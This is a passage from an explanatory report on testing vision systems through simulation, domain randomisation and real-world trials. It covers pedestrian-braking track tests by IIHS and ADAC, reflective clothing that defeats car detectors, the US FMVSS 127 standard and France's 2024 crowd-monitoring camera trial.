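Since e changes while y stays the same, a network that relies on e will often be wrong, so training pushes it to ignore e. For a program that locates a cube, the colour of the wall is part of e. Camera height in crowd counting only partly fits either group. The number of people in a square is the same from any height, but the height determines how many heads are visible and what number belongs in each cell of the density map. Varying the height at random during training can prepare a counting network for different heights, but it can't restore heads that a low camera never recorded.

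### Objects on a table

Muratore and colleagues trace domain randomisation to 1995, when Jakobi and others added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors and then transferred what it had learned to a real robot. In 2016, Sadeghi and Levine trained a network in simulated hallways with varied layouts and textures, and used it to fly a real drone indoors.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to a task that required more precision, locating an object on a table from a single webcam picture. They trained the network on rendered pictures with random lights, slightly different camera positions and up to ten other objects. They gave every surface a random colour, gradient or chequerboard pattern and made no attempt at realism. They reasoned that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might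 look to the network like just another variation.

The method's average error was within 1.5 cm on 480 real photographs of eight simple shapes, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures. A robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

The researchers then left out one kind of variation at a time. Without other objects in the training pictures, the error on cluttered photographs rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Keeping the simulated camera fixed raised the error for an object on its own from 1.3 to 2.0 cm, while leaving out random image noise made almost no difference. With 10,000 training pictures, accuracy fell markedly if they contained fewer than 1,000 different textures.

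The simulated camera varied much less than the textures did. Tobin and colleagues moved it within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm and turned it by up to about 6 degrees, and the real camera stayed in one place during the test. The network could therefore work with a camera whose position the researchers had only estimated, but the experiment provides no evidence about a camera mounted at 3 m instead of 8 m.

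### Which choices matter

Alghonaim and Johns (2020), in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, compared the design choices more systematically. They trained networks to estimate the position and orientation of four simple objects. In the first experiment, the object and background colours were known in advance, and the scenes had no clutter. For each object, they rendered 30,000 training images at each of eight quality levels, then tested the networks on 100 real photographs. The table shows the average errors for five of the levels.

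| Rendering of the training pictures | Error across the picture | Error in depth | Error in angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No directional lights | 4.37 cm | 12.46 cm | 13.0° |
| Lights but no shadows | 1.44 cm | 3.44 cm | 4.6° |
| Low-quality shadows | 1.40 cm | 3.22 cm | 4.1° |
| Medium-quality shadows | 0.83 cm | 2.73 cm | 3.5° |
| Highest quality | 0.53 cm | 2.38 cm | 3.1° |

Directional lights made by far the largest difference, cutting each error by about two-thirds. Crude shadows barely helped, but better ones cut the error across the picture by another 40%. The better shadows appear to have come with a switch to a more advanced renderer, which may explain part of that gain. Smoother edges and other refinements produced smaller gains. All the networks used the same random seed, so training with other seeds might change the order of the top few levels.

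The highest-quality images took 27.2 milliseconds each to render, compared with 8.4 for the lowest. When the researchers fixed the total rendering time and varied the mix of qualities, error was considerably lower once at least a quarter of the images were high-quality, with no clear trend above that share.

In the second experiment, the backgrounds were unfamiliar and the photographs contained objects such as cups, books and candles. Training with both random textures and random clutter gave the best results at every training set size, from 128 to 32,768 pictures. For estimating position, clutter alone was more useful than textures alone. Plain coloured backgrounds and backgrounds taken from real ImageNet photographs did worst. Using real pictures didn't help in itself, perhaps because a flat photograph behind an object never hides part of it.

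These results are compatible with those of Tobin and colleagues. A crude renderer can be good enough for a robot to grasp an object, but realistic light and shadow still make the estimate more accurate. Both studies also found that a network must train with clutter to work with it, which is a reason to include prams, umbrellas and street furniture in a simulated crowd.

The networks still failed in very dark or cluttered scenes, and when another object had the same colour as the target. The simulated range did technically include darkness, since the brightness of the lights could fall to zero. But sampling from a wide range can produce very few examples of its extremes. If a program sets each of three lights independently and uniformly between 0 and 2,000 lux, all three will be below 100 lux in only one picture in 8,000, or about four in a training set of 30,000.

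### When the real world is one of the simulations

The rarity of such pictures also matters in theory. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) studied how much performance a robot loses by training only in randomised simulators, in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*. They represent the simulator as a family of possible worlds that differ in friction or wind, for example, and assume that the real world is one of them. The loss, or gap, in any world is the best achievable score there minus the score of the robot's trained policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

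Part of the proof is short enough to give here. Suppose there are M possible worlds, and some policy has a gap of at most C in every one. Randomised training, if it works perfectly, finds the policy with the best average score, so the average gap of that policy is also at most C. No gap can be negative. Even if the whole loss fell in one world, the gap there would be at most

M × C.

If the real world is in the family, this limit applies to it too.

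For a continuous range of worlds, the chance of drawing exactly the real one is zero, so Chen and colleagues use the probability ν of drawing a world within a small distance ε of it. The limit becomes

C/ν + Lε,

where L is a measure of how quickly the policy's score changes between neighbouring worlds. If a dark street resembles only one simulated scene in 8,000, the first term is 8,000 times C, which is probably too large to be useful. And if the simulator contains nothing like the real conditions, such as water on the lens, there is no limit at all.

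The rest of the proof limits C. Over a task with H steps, the total loss grows roughly in proportion to √H, so a task 100 times as long has about ten times the total loss and a tenth of the loss per step. The loss per step falls because a policy with memory can gradually work out which world it is in and adapt. The result also requires that the robot can get from any situation to any other in a reasonable time. A robot arm usually meets this requirement because it can move back after a mistake, but a car doesn't, because it can't undo hitting a pedestrian.

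A detector that processes each picture separately has no memory, so the √H result doesn't apply to it. The averaging argument does apply, but a detector with a low average miss rate can still miss everyone in one condition, as in the festival example.

### The same laps on a real and a simulated car

The theory assumes that the simulator resembles the real world. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested how far this holds for a one-sixteenth-scale car that drove around an 11-metre indoor track using only a camera and a neural network. They built a copy of the car and track in a simulator and matched the camera's height, lens and frame rate.

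Researchers trained each of three published driving networks twice, once on 30 simulated laps and once on 30 real ones. All six networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track. The researchers then degraded the camera images during driving with 19 digital effects, each at five strengths. They ran one lap of each test in simulation and one on the real car, which produced 285 pairs of results.

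| Effect on the picture | Tests in each world | Passed in simulation | Passed on the real car | Left the track for good in simulation | Left the track for good on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 18 | 7 | 21 | 36 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 | 6 | 8 |

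In the remaining tests, the car left the track briefly but recovered. The researchers also scored each failure by its type and how early in the lap it happened. The score was the same in simulation and on the real car in 58% of the pairs, worse on the real car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Most of the extra failures on the real car came from blur and from changes in brightness, contrast and colour. The failure totals for noise and weather were very similar in the two settings.

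In a separate analysis of 86 tests that the car had passed in simulation, the real car failed 25 (29%). Together with the totals in the table, this implies that roughly 90% of the tests that failed in simulation also failed on the real car. Simulated failures were therefore good evidence of real ones, and more reliable than simulated passes. But the tests were severe enough that the real car failed 72% of them overall, which makes agreement on failures easier to achieve.

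Stocco and colleagues also found that, during normal driving, the simulated and real cars' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable, but their paths were not. The real car made sharper and more frequent corrections. The researchers suggest that image noise and the delay between a command and the wheels moving may explain the difference. A tester who compared only the steering commands would have wrongly concluded that the simulation matched reality.

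Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about cameras. The simulated and real cars used separately trained networks, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the networks. The researchers also added the fog and rain digitally to both sets of pictures. The study therefore compares how a simulated and a real car respond to the same artificial fog, and provides no evidence on whether that fog resembles real fog.

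The results differed for deliberate attacks, which did more harm in simulation than on the real car. The researchers used each network's training images to compute a faint pattern that would make it steer the wrong way. They added the pattern to the camera's pictures, either throughout the lap or only near a curve. In 20 of 36 pairs of tests the outcome was the same, and in the other 16 it was worse in simulation. One network, Chauffeur, passed all 12 attack tests on the real car but only 4 in simulation. The researchers think the clean, predictable pixels of rendered pictures are easier to attack. Some failures found by searching in a simulator will therefore probably disappear with a real camera, although most of the bad viewpoints that ViewFool found carried over to phone videos.

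The simulator could also help to choose which real tests to run. The researchers ran each picture through the network several times with some of its connections randomly switched off, and measured how much the steering angle varied. If they had repeated a passed simulator test on the real car only when this variation was above the median, they would have run 42 real tests instead of 86 and caught 21 of the 25 failures. Choosing 42 tests at random would have caught about 12.

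### Two simulators, one pedestrian detector

A simulated failure may also depend on which simulator the tester uses. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) ran the same pedestrian-warning system in two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The scene was a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right. They varied only the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed.

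A genetic algorithm searched for dangerous scenarios in each simulator. It kept those in which the car came closest to the pedestrian, combined and slightly changed them, and tested the new versions. After 40 runs, the researchers had 400 scenarios from each simulator, all ending in a collision or a near miss. The system failed to detect the pedestrian in a similar number of scenarios from each, 229 from PreScan and 236 from Pro-SiVIC.

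The researchers then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other one.

| Result after switching simulator | Scenarios found in PreScan | Scenarios found in Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failure in both | 78 | 212 |
| Dangerous failure only in the original simulator | 151 | 24 |
| Dangerous failure only in the other simulator | 38 | 0 |
| No dangerous failure in either | 133 | 164 |

Only 34% of the failures found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 90% of those found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. For the PreScan scenarios, the two simulators' verdicts matched 53% of the time, barely more than the 47% or so expected by chance given the number of failures in each.

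Many of the differences had little to do with vision. In 106 of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, the car and pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, because the two programs modelled movement differently. In the other 45, the situation was still dangerous but the system detected the pedestrian. The scenes also looked different. One program showed a man who swung his arms as he ran, and the other showed a woman who pumped hers like a sprinter. Their clothes and the horizon differed too.

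An engineer would have drawn different conclusions from each simulator. In PreScan, most failures occurred when the car was going faster than 68 km/h, and the search found no dangerous scenarios below 36 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction explained most of the failures. The only finding common to both simulators was that the system always failed at 72 km/h or more.

Borg and colleagues and Stocco and colleagues all recommend testing in more than one simulator. A failure that occurs in two simulators is less likely to be a quirk of one program. But a tester who kept only those failures would discard 151 of the 229 from PreScan, some of which could be real. Nobody repeated these scenarios with a real car, so the study can't show which simulator was right when they disagreed. An engineer with limited time on a test track could start with those disagreements, because a real test would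 add the most information there.

### What simulation does well

These disagreements are a reason to be careful with simulated passes, but simulation produces labelled images quickly and with almost no extra work. In Alghonaim and Johns's benchmark, the highest-quality images take 27.2 milliseconds each to render, so 30,000 take less than 14 minutes, and the program supplies the object's exact position in every one. To label a single real photograph, the researchers had to place a printed marker on the object, check its offset with a ruler, take a picture, remove the marker and take another.

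Testers can also use simulation for situations that nobody could stage safely. In Borg and colleagues' 800 original scenarios, the car hit the pedestrian 741 times. Staging that many collisions on a test track, even with dummies, would take a long time and destroy a lot of equipment. Testers also can't ask volunteers to stand in a crowd so dense that people start to fall, but they can simulate one.

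The third advantage is exact repetition. A simulator draws its random values from a number generator, so a tester who saves the generator's starting state can recreate the same scenes. When a supplier releases a new version of its detector, the tester can run both versions on identical scenes, so any difference in the results comes from the detector. The real model car was much harder to keep constant. Stocco and colleagues had to recharge its battery whenever the voltage fell below 11.8 volts, because a weaker battery affected the driving.

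Making simulated tests repeatable still takes some work. In Borg and colleagues' setup, the detector's program ran too slowly and received only about 80% of the messages that Pro-SiVIC sent. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times and used the most common result.

### Starting from an observed failure

Random variation is a way to prepare for unknown conditions. Once a system has failed in use, the developer knows something about the conditions that matter and can generate data for similar ones. Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Fail2Progress* with robots that plan how to move objects. A model predicts what each action will do, for example that everything in a bag will move when the robot lifts the bag. The robot acts and records a failure if the outcome doesn't match the prediction.

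The program then reconstructs the failed scene in a simulator from the robot's sensor data, replacing each object with a simple shape of about the right size, and repeats the action. If the simulated outcome matches the real one, the program attributes the failure to a bad prediction by the model. If the outcomes differ, it attributes the failure to the gap between simulation and reality and takes no further action. For each bad prediction, it generates 20 new scenes that resemble the failed one, chooses actions for which the model's predictions are uncertain, and retrains the model on the results.

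When arranging objects on a table, the retrained model succeeded in 86% of simulated trials. A domain randomisation method that varied the objects and surroundings but not the actions succeeded in 48%. The gap grew with the number of objects, from 31 percentage points with three (90% against 59%) to 46 with seven (82% against 36%).

That comparison understates how much targeting helped, because its randomised scenes were also based on the failed skill. The original model, which had trained on 40,000 simulated actions, succeeded in 11% of trials, and adding 2,000 more general examples raised this only to 16%. However, those examples made up less than 5% of the larger training set, whereas the 20 targeted scenes had their own round of training, so some of the benefit may come from training on them separately. Huang and colleagues report a success rate of about 80% with real robots, but they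 ran only ten trials for each number of objects, and the method did worse when they added noise to the sensor data.

The result is only indirect evidence about cameras, because the robot's model works from groups of 3D points rather than ordinary pictures. Other programs detect the objects and separate them into these groups before the model predicts how they will move. If the detector misses a cup, the prediction starts from the wrong scene. The method also sets aside failures that the simulator can't reproduce, which for a street camera might include water on the lens or glare from wet paving.

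The operator of a street camera could still use this approach. If the system missed someone at dusk, the developer could reconstruct the street, vary the light and the person's position and clothing, and retrain the detector on the results. The benefit could be narrow, since the retraining that Alcorn and colleagues tried on an image classifier helped only with the objects in its training set. The developer would therefore need to test the retrained detector on new footage from the same camera, showing different people.

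## Track tests of pedestrian detection in cars

Borg and colleagues' two simulators disagreed about a pedestrian-warning system, and only a test with a real car could have shown which was right. Safety organisations run such tests on finished cars, using a dummy on a closed track. The camera, headlamps, software and brakes are the ones customers get, so the result doesn't depend on how well a simulator imitates them. But testers can't see inside the system, so when a car doesn't brake, they can't tell whether its software missed the dummy, mistook it for something else, or recognised a pedestrian but didn't expect a collision.

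Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses a camera, radar or both to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Since 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, has rated how well these systems respond to pedestrians.

### How a braking test works

The current test, which IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes, has three scenarios.

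| Scenario | Light | Car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Child runs out from behind parked vehicles | Day | 20 and 40 km/h |
| Adult walks across the road | Dark | 20 and 40 km/h |
| Adult stands near the edge of the lane, facing away | Dark | 40 and 60 km/h |

A platform pulls the crossing dummies into the car's path while a motor swings their legs to imitate walking. Testers do three runs at each speed and repeat the night runs with low and high beams. This makes 30 runs for a car with a camera. The score depends mainly on how much the car slows down on average before it reaches the dummy.

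A short delay has a large effect on that score. A car travelling at speed v, with a steady deceleration a, can stop in time only if it starts braking at least

v/(2a)

seconds before it would have hit the pedestrian. With firm braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 0.7 seconds at 40 km/h. If the car brakes a tenth of a second too late, it hits the dummy at about 15 km/h. A partial reduction in speed therefore suggests that the system reacted late or braked gently, while no reduction suggests that it didn't react at all. An average can hide the difference, since a 50% reduction could mean that the car halved its speed every time, or that it stopped in half the runs and never braked in the others.

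Every run has a pedestrian in danger, so the test measures recall but not precision, and a car that braked for every shadow could still get full marks.

### Pedestrians on dark roads

IIHS began rating pedestrian detection at night because of evidence from real crashes. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (IIHS, 2022) describes Jessica Cicchino's study of nearly 1,500 crashes, which found that cars with pedestrian automatic emergency braking had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes than cars without it. In a subset of nearly 650 crashes with more detailed records, the odds of a pedestrian crash for cars with the system were 32% lower in daylight and 33% lower under artificial light. On unlit roads at night, there was no difference. Only some of the crashes in that subset happened on unlit roads, so the study could have missed a modest benefit there.

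IIHS published its first night ratings in August 2022. According to its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022), 19 of the 23 vehicles had earned one of the top two ratings, superior or advanced, by day, but only 11 did so at night. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in every night test with both low and high beams. Toyota's Tacoma pickup earned no credit, and the company told Insurance Journal that the truck's system could not detect pedestrians at night (*Vehicle Pedestrian Safety Systems Struggle to See in the Dark*, 2022).

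A buyer could not have predicted these results from a car's equipment list. In earlier night trials with eight small SUVs, IIHS found that some cars with both a camera and radar did no better than those with only cameras. The Toyota C-HR did best on low beams, even when the testers fitted it with headlamps that IIHS rates as poor.

### Four outfits and three cars

For its ratings, IIHS dresses the dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tried other clothes. They drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing from either side of the road at night. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

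- a black sweatshirt and trousers
- black clothes with a reflective running jacket
- black clothes with reflective strips, 3 cm wide, on the limbs and joints
- a white sweatshirt and trousers.

The researchers tested each outfit using low beams with no road lighting, 10 lux at the crossing and 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends. They also tested the black outfit using high beams on the unlit road. There were 26 conditions, counting the two crossing directions separately. They ran each condition up to three times, stopping early if the car clearly succeeded or failed twice in a row.

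The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88% of 59, and the Forester in one of 53 (2%). The table shows the average speed reduction on low beams for the CR-V and CX-5, using figures from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Car and road lighting | Black | Jacket | Strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
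| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed at all for black clothes with strips. In the unlit runs on low beams, the CR-V didn't slow for any outfit, so those runs can't show whether the strips did harm. At 20 lux, it slowed by 39% for plain black clothes but not at all when strips were added. The evidence against the strips is stronger for the CX-5, which slowed for plain black clothes at every light level.

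Clothing and lighting also interact. White clothes made no difference to the CR-V on an unlit road, but at 10 lux they raised its speed reduction from 9% to 95%. A tester who started with black clothes in the dark and changed only the clothes or only the lighting would have missed this.

With so few runs in each condition, small differences mean little. A car that stops only half the time will pass both of two runs 25% of the time, and chance could explain why the CR-V did worse with white clothing at 20 lux than at 10. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the results with the strips, which were the same in two cars, at three light levels and from both sides of the road.

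The CR-V and CX-5 had similar collision rates but failed in different ways. Kidd and Spivey give average speed reductions of 22% for the CR-V and 41% for the CX-5, including the runs in which the cars stopped. Without those runs, the averages are about 7% and 33%. The CR-V therefore barely slowed in most of its collisions, while the CX-5 often braked too late or too little.

The Forester hit the dummy only once, in a run with the strips at 10 lux. According to the IIHS release, the car slowed by more than 80% in that run, but this doesn't fit the paper's average of 98% across all runs. If the car had stopped completely 52 times and slowed by 80% once, the average would be 99.6%. The release's table gives 82% for that combination, which is probably the average of five runs, four of them complete stops. If so, the car slowed by only about 10% before it hit the dummy.

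Before this study, IIHS had rated the Forester superior and the CR-V advanced at night, but had not rated the CX-5. The night rating combined results from both headlamp settings, several speeds and two scenarios, so a car could earn an advanced rating even if it never slowed for a pedestrian in black when using its low beams.

### Why reflective strips might defeat a detector

Ordinary cloth scatters light in all directions, while retroreflective material sends most of it back towards the source. The material therefore looks bright to a driver close behind the headlamps. Strips on the limbs and joints also show the walking movement, which people quickly recognise as human.

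It is still unknown why the strips had opposite effects on the two cars. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate bright pieces instead of a complete human form. This explanation is untested, but it fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that image classifiers lose accuracy when a picture's local shapes are broken up. Another untested possibility is that the strips were so bright that the camera reduced its exposure and lost what little detail the black clothes had.

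The jacket results suggest that the two cars may have failed for different reasons. On the unlit road, the CX-5 slowed more for the jacket than for black clothes, so reflective material alone doesn't keep it from slowing. The CR-V never slowed for the jacket, although the jacket covers the upper body in one piece. Testing a dummy with matte white strips in the same places as the reflective ones would help to separate the effects of pattern and brightness. If a car still failed to brake, the pattern would be the more likely cause; otherwise, the brightness would be.

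Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* reports on a night test of six current cars by the German motoring club ADAC. All six stopped for an adult in a simple high-visibility vest, but almost all braked too late or not at all for an adult in standard reflective workwear. All six recognised a child in dark clothes, but only the Mercedes CLA coped when the child wore reflective clothing and a school backpack.

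ADAC first found a speed at which each car could avoid a dummy without reflective clothing, then tested the other outfits at that speed. Every car therefore passed its baseline test, unlike the CR-V on the unlit road, so any later failure could be attributed to the change of clothes. But if the speed was close to the car's limit, even a slight delay in braking would have caused a collision, so braking too late is weaker evidence of a serious fault than not braking at all.

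ADAC suspects that the software detects an object but doesn't classify it as a pedestrian. The problem affected both camera-only cars and cars that also have radar, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. According to Fakti.bg's *ADAC*, the club thinks software updates could help in many cars. It still advises people to wear reflective clothing in the dark, because being visible to drivers outweighs the risk that AEB will react late.

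### Whether random clothing colours would have found it

A scene generator that randomised only the colour of clothing would probably have missed the failure. Its black and white outfits might have revealed the CR-V's erratic response to white, but renderers normally treat coloured cloth as matte, and a matte surface of any colour does not send headlamp light straight back. As with water on the lens, neither more random images nor a worst-case search would have helped.

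If the problem is the broken outline, random patterns like those of Tobin and colleagues would have been more likely to help, because on clothing they would sometimes divide a body into light and dark pieces. If the problem is brightness, the developer would need to simulate the reflective material, the position of the headlamps relative to the camera, and the camera's exposure.

Kidd and Spivey needed only four outfits because they chose them to test a particular weakness. Earlier research had suggested that some clothing could distort the human form that detectors rely on, and road workers wear strips much like the ones they tested. Black clothes with strips are less typical, since most safety clothing is bright orange or yellow. Kidd and Spivey left open whether brighter clothing behind the strips would preserve the person's outline.

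### Building cars to pass the test

Manufacturers respond quickly to tests that affect their ratings. When IIHS made its daytime pedestrian test a condition of its safety awards in 2019, one in five vehicles earned the top rating. Two years later, nearly half of the systems did. Manufacturers responded even faster to a tougher test of braking for other cars. Three of the first 10 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating in April 2024, and IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of the latest 30 did.

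Night performance seems to have improved too. The Ford Explorer and Volkswagen Atlas had only basic night ratings in 2022. In 2025 both won IIHS awards. The Explorer also earned a good pedestrian rating, and the Atlas's award requires at least an acceptable one. The comparison is imperfect because IIHS had merged its day and night ratings by then. Commercial vehicles, which IIHS had not previously tested for crash avoidance, lag behind. Jalopnik's *IIHS Launches New Attack In War To Make Heavy-Duty Trucks* reports that poor and marginal ratings were common in the first tests of large vans and pickups, although two electric vans did well with pedestrians.

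Better ratings don't show how much of the improvement carries over to pedestrians who differ from the test dummies. Test organisations use standard dummies so that results are comparable, and Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage manufacturers to design software around the dummy. *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (IIHS, 2026) lists the 2026 CX-5 as a winner of the institute's top award. The award requires a good pedestrian rating but doesn't depend on how the car responds to reflective strips. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, greatly expanded its range of test situations in 2026 but still doesn't vary pedestrians' clothing, according to Auto.cz.

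The IIHS tests also cover a narrow range of road situations. The car always drives straight towards a single adult or child. The tests don't include turns or roads with limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, two situations in which Cicchino found no benefit from pedestrian AEB. No test has a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road, as a woman was doing when a self-driving Uber killed her in Tempe in 2018. The tests also don't include crowds, such as one leaving a stadium, where people hide one another and several may step into the road at once.

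### The US federal standard

In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a stricter requirement for new cars and light trucks, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). These vehicles must avoid contact with pedestrians at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), by day and at night, and brake for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Rule*. Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the test scenario where a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction.

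IIHS gives partial credit to a car that slows before hitting the dummy, but the federal standard doesn't allow contact. With the same firm braking, a car has to start braking 20 metres from the pedestrian at 64 km/h, compared with about 8 metres at 40 km/h. In 2022 only the Pathfinder avoided all contact in IIHS's night tests, which were run at speeds up to 60 km/h.

Most manufacturers originally had until 1 September 2029 to comply. An industry group challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposal, open for comment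 for 60 days after its official publication.

NHTSA says it extended the deadline because 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension an unnecessary delay and points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. But the 2022 night ratings suggest that having AEB doesn't mean a car can meet the new standard. The preliminary results could justify more time for development, but they are also evidence that pedestrians need better systems soon.

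NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers have complained of AEB reacting to the shadows of overpasses. A lower threshold for braking would probably help a car stop for more dummies but also cause more false braking with traffic close behind.

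## The French trial of crowd-monitoring cameras, 2024

In a French trial of crowd-monitoring cameras around the 2024 Paris Games, operators recorded thousands of alerts from real stations, streets and stadiums and noted which were false, but they seldom checked what the software had missed. The IIHS tests have the opposite gap, because they measure recall but not precision.

A law of 19 May 2023 allowed police forces and transport companies to analyse security video in real time at sporting and cultural events with a high risk of terrorism or serious injury, and on the transport serving them. It banned face recognition and left every decision about an alert to a human operator. It also provided for an evaluation, which the government assigned to a committee of users of the system and independent members, including MPs, senators and academics. According to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation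 de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the trial covered about 30 events, 70 places and 800 cameras. It cost about €0.9 million.

### Four operators and two suppliers

Four organisations took part:

- The Paris police mostly put up temporary cameras, many of which sent their pictures over the 4G phone network. They used up to about 190 cameras in one test, but fewer than ten at most Olympic sites.
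- RATP, which runs the Paris metro, analysed up to 300 of its 14,000 station cameras at a time.
- SNCF, the national railway, also analysed up to 300 at a time, out of 11,000 in stations around Paris.
- The city of Cannes used 17 street cameras, first at its film festival in May 2024 and then at three events later in the year.

Before choosing suppliers, the interior ministry had a national testing laboratory run five competing products on specially made video collections. Measured performance counted for 37% of the final mark and price for 40%. Wintics came first for the Paris region and for public transport, and Videtics for the region that includes Cannes. The ministry had barred any company from coming first in more than one region, because it wanted to try several products. But Cannes was the only participant outside the Paris region, so nearly all the results concern Wintics. The results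 can't show which company's software was better, because the two products were never used on the same scenes during the trial.

A decree listed eight types of event that the software could be used to detect: abandoned objects, weapons, a person or vehicle going the wrong way, a person or vehicle in a prohibited area, someone on the ground after a fall, sudden crowd movements, excessive crowd density and the start of a fire. SNCF and RATP each tested four of these (prohibited areas, crowd movements, density and abandoned objects). Only Cannes tested weapon detection. Wintics had left out weapon detection because it thought its software wasn't good enough at it.

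### Setting up a camera

Staff calibrated the software at each site in two steps. They first chose which events it should detect on each camera, drew a zone on the camera's image and set a threshold, such as a number of people per square metre. They then ran the software on live video without acting on the alerts, and adjusted the zones and thresholds until the software produced fewer false alerts. A representative of the interior ministry had to supervise both steps, which limited the time available. SNCF spent nearly two weeks on calibration before its early events, RATP spent ten days before the Olympics, and Cannes had four days before the festival.

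The software didn't learn from the video it analysed during the trial. The committee therefore attributes the improvement that all the operators saw over time to better settings, more practised staff and closer contact with the suppliers.

Perspective made the zones hard to draw. A person standing safely on a platform could set off an alert for being on the track, because their head and chest covered part of the track in the picture. By similar triangles, if a camera is at height c, a point at height z above the platform covers a spot that is

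c/(c − z)

times as far from the base of the camera. RATP generally mounts its cameras 2.5 to 2.7 m above the platform and 2.7 to 3 m from its edge. With the camera at 2.6 m, the head of a person 1.7 m tall covers a spot 2.9 times as far away as their feet. Suppose the edge is 2.8 m from the camera and the person stands 1.8 m towards it, with a metre of platform still in front of them. Their head appears 5.2 m towards the track, or 2.4 m past the edge.

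Software can avoid this error by using the position of the feet, but in a crowd the feet are usually the first part of a person to disappear from view. In the committee's own example, someone sitting on the edge of the platform is in danger and appears in the image on both the platform and the track. A zone that excludes everyone whose body overlaps the platform would miss that person.

An alert gave the operator only the camera, the time and the type of event, without marking the person or object that had caused it. RATP would have liked a marker. SNCF preferred its staff to examine the picture without being influenced by the software, though the staff sometimes had trouble finding what had caused an alert.

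### What changed after calibration

Results in the field differed from those in the laboratory. The committee attributes this partly to the size of people in the training images, since the same software performed very differently depending on the camera's position. Nearby cameras produced fewer false alerts than distant ones. The software also worked better in enclosed spaces, such as station corridors, than in the open, possibly because the cameras were positioned differently.

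Operators had calibrated many cameras in fine weather before the Olympics, but the Games began with heavy storms. Detection of some event types got worse, and operators temporarily switched off some of the cameras. They had calibrated the cameras in the right places but not across the range of weather, so testing on more fine days would not have exposed the problem.

The software was much less effective at night, although its designers had intended infrared to let it work without street lighting. This was a serious limitation for the railways, because most people who walk onto the tracks do so at night.

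At Gare du Nord, SNCF added furniture for the Games and storms left puddles. The software mistook both for abandoned luggage. Of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics, 168 were false. Station furniture accounted for 94 of these, and reflections, puddles and lighting for another 35.

A knock, vandalism or maintenance could also move a camera. The zone then covered the wrong part of the scene, causing both false alerts and misses until someone recalibrated the camera. Mounting cameras higher protects them from damage and theft but loses some detail in the picture. For some of the temporary police cameras, the 4G network could not always carry enough frames per second for the software to work properly.

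At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing site, the software reported moving branches, animals and insects as intruders. In stations, it had trouble distinguishing people on the tracks from passengers getting on and off trains, and a dense crowd could hide someone who was in the prohibited area.

### Counting tightly packed people

Crowd density is the measurement most directly connected with the danger of crushing. The committee found that the software sometimes struggled to count people standing close together, particularly in the police tests, where the committee attributed the problem to the height of the cameras. The software also did worse when cameras were too close to the crowd, because people's bodies were only partly visible.

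Both problems fit the geometry described at the start: a high camera makes each head smaller, and a low one hides most of it. Cross-dataset tests of crowd counters also suggest that a product that counts well in one camera's view may need a different threshold or model in another's.

Many operators also set the density threshold high to avoid bothering staff with false alerts. The committee gives the example of a threshold of more than ten people at a density above 5 per square metre. According to the committee, this practice is why there were no density alerts at the Cannes festival.

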